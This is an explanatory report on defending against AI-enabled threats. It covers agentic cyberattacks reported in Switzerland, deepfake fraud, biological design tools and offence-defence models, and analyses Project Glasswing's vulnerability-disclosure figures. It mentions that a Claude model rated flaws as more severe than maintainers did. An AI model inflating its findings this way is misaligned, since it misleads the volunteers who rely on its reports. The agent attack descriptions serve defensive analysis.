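# Using AI to defend against AI-enabled threats and to strengthen social cohesion

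## AI threats and what it means to answer them with AI

Defensive use of AI means using an AI system to prevent, detect, limit or repair a harm. These are mainly harms that AI has made easier to cause, such as computer break-ins, fraud with cloned voices, or mass-produced propaganda. Examples include a program that searches a company's code for security holes before criminals find them and a filter that flags artificial voices on a phone line. The term also covers less obvious uses, such as a chatbot that helps a divided town draft a statement most residents can accept, on the theory that people who still trust each other are harder to deceive or to set against one another.

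Interest in defence comes largely from the limits of the main alternative. Developers and governments mostly try to stop misuse at the source, by testing a model before release and training it to refuse dangerous requests. This does little about open-weight models, whose parameters are published, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and remove the safeguards. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that is right, training today's best model to refuse a request delays misuse by about a year at most, because by then people can get a comparable open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

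### Five threats

Cyberattacks run by AI agents are the most current of these threats. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced its first reports of attacks involving such agents. Its notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, describes how an agent looks for a weakness, picks a suitable attack tool, evaluates the result and plans its next step. If a defence blocks it, the agent switches to another known method. Human intruders have long worked this way, and agents also tend to get in by the usual routes, through default or easily guessed passwords and publicly known flaws. But agents often need only a fraction of the time a person would, which leaves the victim less time to notice the attack.

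Two days later Florian Schütz, who directs the centre, confirmed five attacks, four of them successful, as The Hacker News reported in *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three succeeded, without causing major disruption. By 2 December the figures had changed again. Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports attacks on ten institutions in four sectors, only three of them successful. The successful attacks hit one of the six cantonal authorities targeted, an IT service provider and an educational institution. Two attacks on financial firms failed. A running total of successes cannot fall from four to three, and Netzwoche does not explain the drop. These numbers don't give a reliable success rate, particularly since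 an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt.

More is publicly known about the university in Lugano than about any other victim. Intruders took data on roughly 8,000 of its users in mid-November. Its operating director, Alan Valnegri, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and exploited a flaw in an online form builder. His evidence was that the system logs showed the intruder opening all the files at once. An ordinary script could leave the same trace, so the attribution to AI is plausible but not established.

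Other governments report much the same. Italy's computer emergency team described agents that broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News, and the British cyber security centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Canada's government found unauthorised activity in its networks and attributes it, apparently with some caution, to attackers with AI tools, according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP* (2026). The Swiss centre adds that the number of attack agents anyone can reach over the internet has almost doubled since October, though this figure doesn't directly measure how many people use them.

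Fraud with synthetic media is older and touches more people. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI to look or sound real. *Hot topics* (2026), the Swiss NCSC's running list of warnings, reports that about ten seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice convincingly, and that face swaps take seconds and little effort. Criminals use deepfakes for blackmail and to stage interviews in which a public figure recommends a fraudulent investment.

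Mass persuasion may not cost its targets any money, and they may never notice it. A language model can hold separate conversations with many thousands of people and fit its arguments to each one. Controlled experiments have found that such conversations change some people's minds. The same models can write for large numbers of fake accounts that pass as independent citizens, and researchers call a coordinated group of these a malicious AI swarm. It is unclear how far the experimental results apply to people scrolling past a post, since the volunteers agreed to sit through a conversation.

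Biological design tools are AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences, usually to find medicines and enzymes. Someone could use one to redesign a toxin so that it still works but no longer resembles the original. Companies that make DNA to order have relied on that resemblance to screen their customers' requests. Bengio and colleagues also report that general AI models now surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. A high benchmark score is not enough to make a weapon, which also requires materials and laboratory skill.

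Falling trust is partly a consequence of the other threats. People who know that a voice can be faked may doubt a real one, and a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is synthetic. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage for the politician the liar's dividend. Falling trust has the weakest link to AI of these threats. Trust in government fell for decades in the United States before AI could generate video from text, and it is hard to say how much AI has added to the decline.

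### The vocabulary of attack and repair

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. It protects users only once they install it, so a company's servers can stay vulnerable for months after the software's maker releases a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about or use before any patch exists.

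The Swiss advice is mostly about flaws that already have fixes, rather than zero-days. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Schütz as saying that an agent "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. His centre therefore demands that organisations install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. It also recommends multi-factor authentication and the principle of least privilege, under which each account gets only the access rights it needs, to limit what an attacker can reach with a stolen password.

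Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and the Swiss NCSC notes that the AI agents they use work equally well for criminals. Developers can't solve this by making a model refuse all hacking requests, because it would then be useless to the people who defend hospitals and banks. One response is trusted access, in which the developer vets users and gives those who pass a model with fewer safeguards for legitimate security work. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic shared a flaw-finding model with selected organisations before everyone else, follows similar reasoning.

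Detectors sometimes produce false positives, flagging harmless items as harmful. When most items are harmless, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a bank receives 100,000 genuine calls and ten fraudulent ones a day, and its voice detector wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls, staff will face 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones.

The defence is meant to preserve social cohesion and societal resilience. Social cohesion is trust between people and in shared institutions, together with a willingness to cooperate across group lines. It doesn't require agreement; a society can argue fiercely about taxes and remain cohesive as long as the losers accept the result and the two sides still deal with each other. Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand, absorb and recover from harm that nobody prevented. *Societal Capacity Assessment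 Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) divides resilience into coping and adaptive capacity to make it measurable. Coping capacity covers what helps in the immediate aftermath of a shock, such as emergency services or the share of systems whose owners install patches. Adaptive capacity covers slower measures that change how exposed a country is, such as training security staff or screening DNA orders. The framework also includes vulnerability, which it uses more broadly than the software term to mean background conditions that make a society easier to hurt, such as poverty or dependence on digital services.

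When they tried the scheme on Australia with public data, they could not tell whether the country's performance on resilience was good enough, because they had no agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of answering AI threats with AI goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. He assumed that people can rarely stop a technology for good but can often change which one arrives first. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for funders and governments, called differential technology development. They distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous; defensive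 technologies, which reduce the harm it does to others; and substitutes, which deliver the same benefit more safely. The order in which technologies arrive matters because, for example, a vaccine platform that is ready before a new pathogen spreads is far more useful than the same platform a year later.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a political case for defensive technology in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He sought a position between those who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible and those who wanted to slow it, and called it d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, and also for decentralised or democratic. He argued that technologies which favour defence save lives and also let small communities look after themselves without a powerful protector. Where attack is easy, people end up either dominated by an aggressor or dependent on whoever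 can keep the aggressor out. He therefore worried about safety plans that hand control of AI to a few companies or a world authority. He sorted defence into physical protection, protection against disease, cyber defence and what he called info defence, which helps people judge claims. He distinguished the last two by whether reasonable people agree who the attacker is, as they do in cyber defence but often don't in info defence.

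That distinction matters for anything meant to strengthen cohesion. Few people would defend stealing a bank's customer records, but labelling posts as misleading requires a judgement about what is true, and the people whose posts are labelled will regard it as an attack. The difficulty for d/acc as a whole is that "defensive" describes a use more often than a technology, as the penetration-testing agents show. Speeding up defence may speed up attack as well, and Buterin's programme needs a way to tell the two apart beforehand.

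*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, offers a more practical scheme. It starts from the premise, as Gandhi and colleagues summarise it, that changing what AI systems can do will become less effective as training costs fall and more people deploy powerful systems without safeguards. The paper traces a harm from the use of an AI system to the first injury and then to the wider damage, and describes three ways society could intervene. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence keeps an attempt from hurting anyone, and remedy limits the damage after someone has been hurt. For example, if criminals use cloned voices to ask pensioners for money, a law can help avoid the harm by making the fraud riskier for them, phones can defend against it by warning of a synthetic voice, and banks can remedy it by freezing the transfer and refunding the victim.

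Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add a second reason why control of the model is not enough, which is that much of what a system can do no longer depends on the model alone. A weaker model can catch up by using more computation on each answer. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on a series of benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Outsiders can also build software around a model that gives it tools and lets several copies work together, and once someone publishes the method, it spreads freely. A developer cannot test for all of this before release. However, they concede that advances in the base model may remain the main constraint, and they present societal resilience as a complement to other forms of governance.

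This view has since entered the main international documents. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, expects that safeguards will fail to prevent some incidents. It lists measures to limit the resulting harm, including stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to unfamiliar threats. It leaves open whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. The Singapore Consensus of July 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, added societal resilience as a fourth research area alongside risk assessment, development and control, arguing that growing misuse had shown prevention alone to be insufficient. It calls for AI tools that favour defenders, faster patching, shared reporting of serious incidents and worldwide screening of DNA orders. These are research priorities, and their inclusion is not evidence that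 they work.

### Who gains when both sides speed up

Answering AI threats with AI assumes that defence can keep pace with attack. The offence-defence balance describes how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders, at a given level of spending by both. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They concluded that in both land invasions and attacks through software flaws, extra investment favours the attacker while both sides spend little and the defender once both spend a great deal.

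In a land war, a defender with few soldiers cannot cover a long border, so adding soldiers to both sides helps the invader, who can choose to attack a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, larger armies no longer help the invader in the same way. Software behaves similarly if the number of flaws is limited. In an example simpler than the paper's formal model, a program has ten flaws, each side finds any given flaw with the same probability *x*, and the defender immediately repairs whatever it finds. An attacker can use a flaw only if it finds one that the defender missed, which for each flaw has the probability *x*(1 − *x*). With *x* at 1%, the chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is under 10%. It rises to 61% at *x* = 10% and 94% at *x* = 50%, then falls to 39% at 95% and back under 10% at 99%. If AI raises *x* far enough for both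 sides, the defender benefits, even though the attacker has the same AI.

There are good reasons to think that attackers will gain from AI before defenders do, since a defender has to repair every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British cyber security centre, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had lain hidden for years, according to The Record. Defenders are partly responsible for the wave. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and somebody has to write, test and install a repair for each one. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* says that AI may greatly improve defences in the future, but in the near term it makes life easier for attackers.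 Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cyber security agency, fears that several incidents at once will overwhelm defenders, according to Cyprus Mail's *German cyber chief warns firms, state ill-prepared for AI attacks* (2026).

Two security practitioners quoted in tio.ch's *Accelerano i ciberattacchi alle aziende svizzere*, who help companies recover from break-ins, are a little less pessimistic. Ernesto Hartmann of the Swiss firm InfoGuard says AI agents take so many actions in a short time that they sometimes attract more attention than a skilled human would, but the clean-up takes longer because someone has to trace what each action did. Cyrill Brunschwiler of Compass Security says the large software makers also use AI to find and close security holes, and he is cautiously optimistic that the balance between attackers and defenders will steady within two years. Both sell security services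 and see only their own clients, so their views are informed opinion rather than measurement.

A small model helps to show what the disagreement turns on. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, with invented numbers. Suppose that attackers find a given flaw at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d* per year, each at random and independently of the other. Once defenders have found it, the fix takes a time *T*, which includes writing the patch and getting people to install it. The defenders win the race if they find the flaw first, which has the probability *d*/(*a* + *d*), and if the attackers then fail to find it during the repair, which has the probability exp(−*aT*). The chance that the fix comes first is the product:

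P = *d*/(*a* + *d*) × exp(−*aT*)

With *a* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8 and *T* = 0.25 years (about three months), this is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The table shows how the result changes when AI speeds up different parts of the race.

| What changes | *a* | *d* | *T* (years) | Chance that the fix comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 76% |
| Both sides find flaws ten times faster | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 49% |
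| Both find ten times faster and fixes take a tenth of the time | 2 | 8 | 0.025 | 76% |
| Only defenders find ten times faster | 0.2 | 8 | 0.25 | 93% |
| Only attackers find ten times faster | 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 17% |

When both sides speed up equally, defenders still find the flaw first as often as before. They lose ground only because repairs now take longer relative to the search. The toy version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument assumed that a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it, which the pessimists in effect deny. If the repair time *T* can shrink along with everything else, equal access to AI does defenders no harm. If it stays at three months because hospitals can't restart their servers during the working day, finding flaws faster makes matters worse. The last two rows show that a head start helps defenders considerably, which is the reasoning behind trusted access.

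The model favors defenders in one respect, by assuming that attackers search no harder during the repair than before it. In practice, a published patch shows attackers where to look, because they can compare the old code with the new. If the attackers' rate rises to 4 a year once the defenders have found the flaw, and everything else stays at its starting value, the chance falls from 76% to 29%. Cutting *T* to one day brings it back to 79%, which is roughly the argument for the Swiss 24-hour rule.

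Because defenders must repair every flaw, their chances fall as the number of flaws grows. With ten independent flaws at the starting values, they win all ten races only 6 or 7 times in a hundred. With both sides ten times faster and *T* unchanged, they do so less than once in a thousand. Losing a race need not lead to disaster, because an intruder who gets through one hole still has to move through the network unnoticed, and least privilege and good monitoring are meant to make that hard. The model covers only the first line of defence. In July 2026, for instance, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the outcome then depended on how quickly the company noticed.

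### Four questions for any defensive use

Some of the best defences use no AI. Reports of fraudulent calls in the name of Swiss authorities fell by over 75% in July 2026 after Switzerland extended a caller ID rule to calls from abroad that use spoofed Swiss numbers, according to the Swiss NCSC. Other causes may have contributed to the fall, but an AI system for detecting scam calls should still be judged by what it adds to a simple rule like this one.

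A developer's account of its own product is weak evidence that the product works. A laboratory test against known attacks is better, although real attackers adapt. A randomised experiment can show that a tool changed what people did or believed, though often only over a few weeks and among volunteers. Performance in the field matters most, but field numbers are the hardest to interpret, as with the shifting Swiss counts.

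Attackers can also use some of the abilities that help defenders. AI that finds software flaws is plainly useful to both, so much depends on who gets it first and how long the lead lasts. A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can presumably talk others into one. Software that screens DNA orders is different, because a criminal gains little from owning it except a chance to practise getting past it.

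Defences also differ in who has to adopt them. A tool that one software maker can run on its own code protects millions of people who never hear of it. With a patch, every owner of an affected system has to act, and smaller German companies, according to Plattner, often lack the people and knowledge for cyber security. A platform or government has to install tools for public debate, and citizens from opposing camps have to use them, including those who don't want to be reconciled.

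## Project Glasswing: finding software flaws before attackers do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to organisations whose software millions of people rely on, instead of selling it to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers had anything as good. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Thomas Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

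On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company guessed that the head start might last 6 to 12 months. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class by then, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

According to Mosk, Mythos Preview's ability to hack came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Anthropic did not train it to hack. Given access to a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, picks out places that might fail, tests them and writes a report with a working exploit. This work could take a skilled person weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed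 all the steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, though nobody was defending the network.

Some partners quickly found flaws in their own products. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it counts flaws that were fixed.

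### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Anthropic itself also scans open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this code, and commercial products contain a great deal of it. By May the company had scanned more than 1,000 projects.

Each finding starts as a candidate, a crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has found and no human has checked. By February Anthropic had brought in outside researchers to check findings, so that maintainers, the people who look after a project, would see fewer false alarms. Six security firms now do most of this work. Their staff try to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Other candidates go to maintainers unchecked, sometimes because the maintainers asked to see everything. The maintainers then decide whether to write a patch. They may also publish an advisory, a public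 notice with a catalogue number, so that users know what to update. The main catalogue is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and the code-hosting site GitHub runs another.

Anthropic normally keeps the details of a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, to leave users time to install the update. From January 2027 it plans a 30-day period for high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

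Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with a running count for each step. The table compares its figures for 2 November with those for 22 May, which come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
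| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, reviewers had checked 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports came through the security firms. The other 3,225, or 63%, went to maintainers unchecked, so the reports are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, twice the share in May. Over the same months, the share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%.

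Coopersmith (2026) noted on a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that Anthropic's reports had gone to 281 projects in May. By November they had gone to 680. Over that period, the number of candidate flaws grew by about 91 a day, reports by 21 and patches by 3. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if Anthropic sent no more. In June, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years just to send out its backlog (Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He assumed that all the candidates would be worth reporting, and many will not be.

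These figures exclude the partners' own code, for which Anthropic claims far larger numbers. Anthropic says partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It separately reported 5,500 from its own open-source scanning up to October, apparently an earlier version of the count that stood at 6,009 in November. It rated more than 33,000 of all these flaws high or critical.

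The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic is the only source for both numbers. Many of these flaws may never appear in a public catalogue, because a company such as Cloudflare can repair its own servers without customers installing anything. The 129,000 figure does not measure repairs, and it would be a mistake to divide the 629 patches by it.

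### 629 patches or 217

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company hasn't changed them since posting it. A matching hash doesn't show that the finding is correct. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry's status and severity become public once the report has gone out, and the project's name only when the disclosure window closes.

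Garrity has gone through the ledger several times. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports his breakdown of the 7,349 entries it had in November. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings leaves 5,276. Of these, 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but had no recorded fix, 193 had not yet been sent, and 217 were labelled "fixed".

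Some of the percentages in the article are wrong. It says the 4,866 are almost 13% of the 5,276 valid entries, but they are 92% of those entries and 13% of all 37,966 candidates. The 217 fixes are 0.57% of the candidates, slightly more than the "less than 0.5%" in the article. Candidates are a poor base for this percentage, since a maintainer can't be expected to patch a flaw that nobody has reported. Of the 5,083 ledger entries that had been reported (4,866 plus 217), 4.3% had been fixed.

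That total of 5,083 nearly matches the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard, but the dashboard lists almost three times as many fixes, 629 compared with Garrity's 217. The dashboard counts reported flaws for which, to Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied or published an advisory. Anthropic finds some of these unannounced fixes by having Claude search the projects' code for them. Garrity counts only entries publicly labeled "fixed".

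A delay in labelling probably explains part of the gap. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) could already identify the projects behind the 202 entries marked fixed in early September, which suggests that an entry gets that label only when Anthropic reveals the finding. But the dashboard already counted 421 patches then. A 45-day wait on all of those would have ended by November, yet the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the meantime, while the dashboard gained 208. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and may be behind. The dashboard's total of 629 is probably closer to the number of flaws repaired, but outsiders can look up only the 217 in the ledger.

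The duplicates matter more for maintainers than the labels do. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. By November the dashboard showed 3,225, because Anthropic had found that many reported findings duplicated its other findings and had stopped counting the duplicates. The drop is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger. If most of those duplicates came from the unverified reports, about a third of the unverified reports repeated something already on Anthropic's list.

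### What changed at the large firms

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied a different group, the large firms with early access. He collected all 176,384 vulnerabilities that entered the CVE catalogue between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 from a Chinese database, and matched them to 13 Glasswing members (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May). He compared these members with 267 Chinese firms that make similar products, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TP-Link. He chose Chinese firms because Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control from using any of its models.

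His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same months. With *N* for the number of vulnerabilities a firm publishes in a month, he estimates

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing many more flaws than a small vendor. The month effect removes changes that affect all firms at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm that has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth among firms with access if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Between October 2025 and September 2026, β was 0.784. Since *e* to the power 0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms' disclosures, or roughly 36 more per firm per month.

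The assumption of equal growth holds up in his main checks. The groups did not diverge before the model arrived, he finds no effect when he pretends the launch happened a year earlier, and leaving out any single Glasswing firm changes the result little. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules after April, which would have made the gap look larger than it was.

Two other checks give smaller numbers. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms such as Adobe and Intel, disclosures rose by about 40%, and the statistical evidence is weaker. He had to end this comparison in May, when the effect was still building, and some of the 26 may have been among the organisations that Anthropic never named. Chinese firms also had no access to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to everyone else in February. When he added a separate term for Opus 4.6, the estimated effect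 of Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. The increase is real, but the "more than doubled" estimate probably includes some of the effect of ordinary AI tools.

The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that can't be found without understanding what the software is meant to do, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as the memory errors that AI finds most easily. After gaining access, the firms' own teams published about 32 internally found flaws a month, up from 4. The median time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Mosk takes this as a sign that the firms were finding new flaws and not just releasing old ones, though a firm may also reserve a number only when its fix is ready.

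He found no slowdown in repairs either. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings on to vendors, records when it reports a flaw and when the vendor fixes it. Its records show that the Glasswing firms were, if anything, quicker after April, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The firms were still slow, though, since before they had the model they had fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days. The Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, took a median of one day to pass on a fix, as before.

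These measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published yet. Glasswing partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws after one month, whereas Mosk's estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month. Mosk concludes that the capacity to fix flaws may be the bottleneck for those that remain hidden.

Outside researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and earn rewards called bug bounties, had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and was just as likely to stay active. The change is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years for researchers who had done more than half their work there. Some of the fall may also continue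 a drift that began in 2025. Even so, it suggests that some of the benefit spread to firms outside the programme, because experienced researchers moved to code the model had not searched.

The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited before or within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, about two thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. Most of the decline came from zero-days. But the share can fall because a firm publishes more flaws. If attackers exploit two of 100 published flaws, and later two of 200, the share halves but the firm suffers as many attacks as before. Something like this happened here, since neither the number of exploited flaws nor the number of zero-days changed measurably relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

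Mosk calls the drop in the share suggestive. His more solid result is that attackers apparently did not use the extra flaws, even though, compared with the non-Chinese firms, public exploit code for Glasswing firms' flaws grew about as fast as disclosures. The counts are small, so a doubling of attacks on these firms would have been visible in the data, but a moderate rise or fall might not have been. If finding flaws early does prevent zero-days, the drop should come later, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in the summer.

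The firms Anthropic chose are among the largest software makers in the world, with security teams that could make good use of the model, so a smaller firm might gain less. The data consist of disclosures, so they depend on what each firm decides to publish as well as on what it finds. A vendor's patch date also does not show whether hospitals or town halls have installed the patch.

### The work left to maintainers

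Anthropic attributes the small number of open-source patches to a shortage of people. In May it wrote that progress in security now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than on how quickly anyone could find them. On 8 October it said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Twenty-five days later it had about 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

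Several maintainers also told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, partly because other people were flooding them with poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to match the pace of its reports to what maintainers can absorb. In May it said that serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average leaves out bugs still waiting for a fix, and maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported.

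Firms that fix their own code fare better. Enterprise customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool, running on a weaker public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These firms employ the people who write and approve fixes, whereas an open-source maintainer may be one volunteer with a day job. This difference explains most of the apparent contradiction between Mosk, who found no slowdown in repairs, and Garrity, who found that almost none were completed. Mosk measured companies with paid security teams and the distributions that pass on fixes, while Garrity measured a queue of reports to 680 open-source projects.

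In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service through which maintainers can request a scan of their project and sort the results themselves. This shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers, which is the main complaint in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its example is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By 6 November he had examined 34 of them, found that 19 (56%) were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. An earlier batch of five reports had yielded one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives.

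At a 94% confirmation rate, about 2 of the 34 curl reports should have been false, so the two results must involve different kinds of reports, different standards, or both. The 94% covers only findings that the security firms reviewed, and most reports now go out unreviewed. Anthropic also counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if it duplicates a known one or the maintainers won't fix it because attackers could hardly reach the code. Garrity is therefore right to suspect that the rate doesn't account for duplicates. Stenberg instead judged whether each finding was a vulnerability in curl. His test is the relevant one for a maintainer deciding whether to read the next report, although a single project can't show how often reports fail it elsewhere.

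Claude tended to rate flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Among ledger findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside firms had already lowered many of Claude's ratings in May, when they agreed that 62% of the findings it had rated high or critical belonged in those classes. Inflated ratings take up volunteers' time because volunteers use severity to decide what to fix first.

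The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, went further in June. He called the project a fantastic PR move, found "something fishy" in data that showed many flaws and almost no patches, and objected that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures it won't open to inspection. The ledger has since addressed some of his objections, though slowly and with the discrepancies described above. The public still can't check the figure of 129,000 partner flaws.

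Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, though he offered no measurements of his own. Outside testers disagree, at least on exploitation. The US government's AI testing centre gave Mythos Preview 57.2 on a benchmark called ExploitBench, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an academic test with 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5. Turning a known flaw into an attack is a different skill from discovering an unknown one, so the tests don't fully settle his claim.

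Garrity's other main argument is that attackers have used hardly any of the flaws. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published this year, and knows of two that attackers exploited. One was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server. Garrity concludes that the launch oversold the danger. But attackers would also exploit few of the flaws if defenders were fixing them in time.

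Two out of 442 is also close to normal. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1% of published flaws within three months, so we would expect about four, and fewer if some entries are less than three months old. Garrity and Mosk agree on the broader trend. In August, Garrity noted on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of published flaws had risen steeply while the number that attackers exploit had not.

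### What a slow fix costs

How much the queue matters depends on when attackers get comparable tools. In the race model from the previous section, *a* and *d* are the yearly rates at which attackers and defenders find a given flaw, and *T* is the repair time. The table uses *d* = 8, the rate for defenders with faster tools, and varies *a* and *T*. The rates are invented, as before.

| Repair time *T* | Attackers without such tools (*a* = 0.2) | Attackers with them (*a* = 2) |
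|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 97% | 74% |
| Three months | 93% | 49% |
| One year | 80% | 11% |

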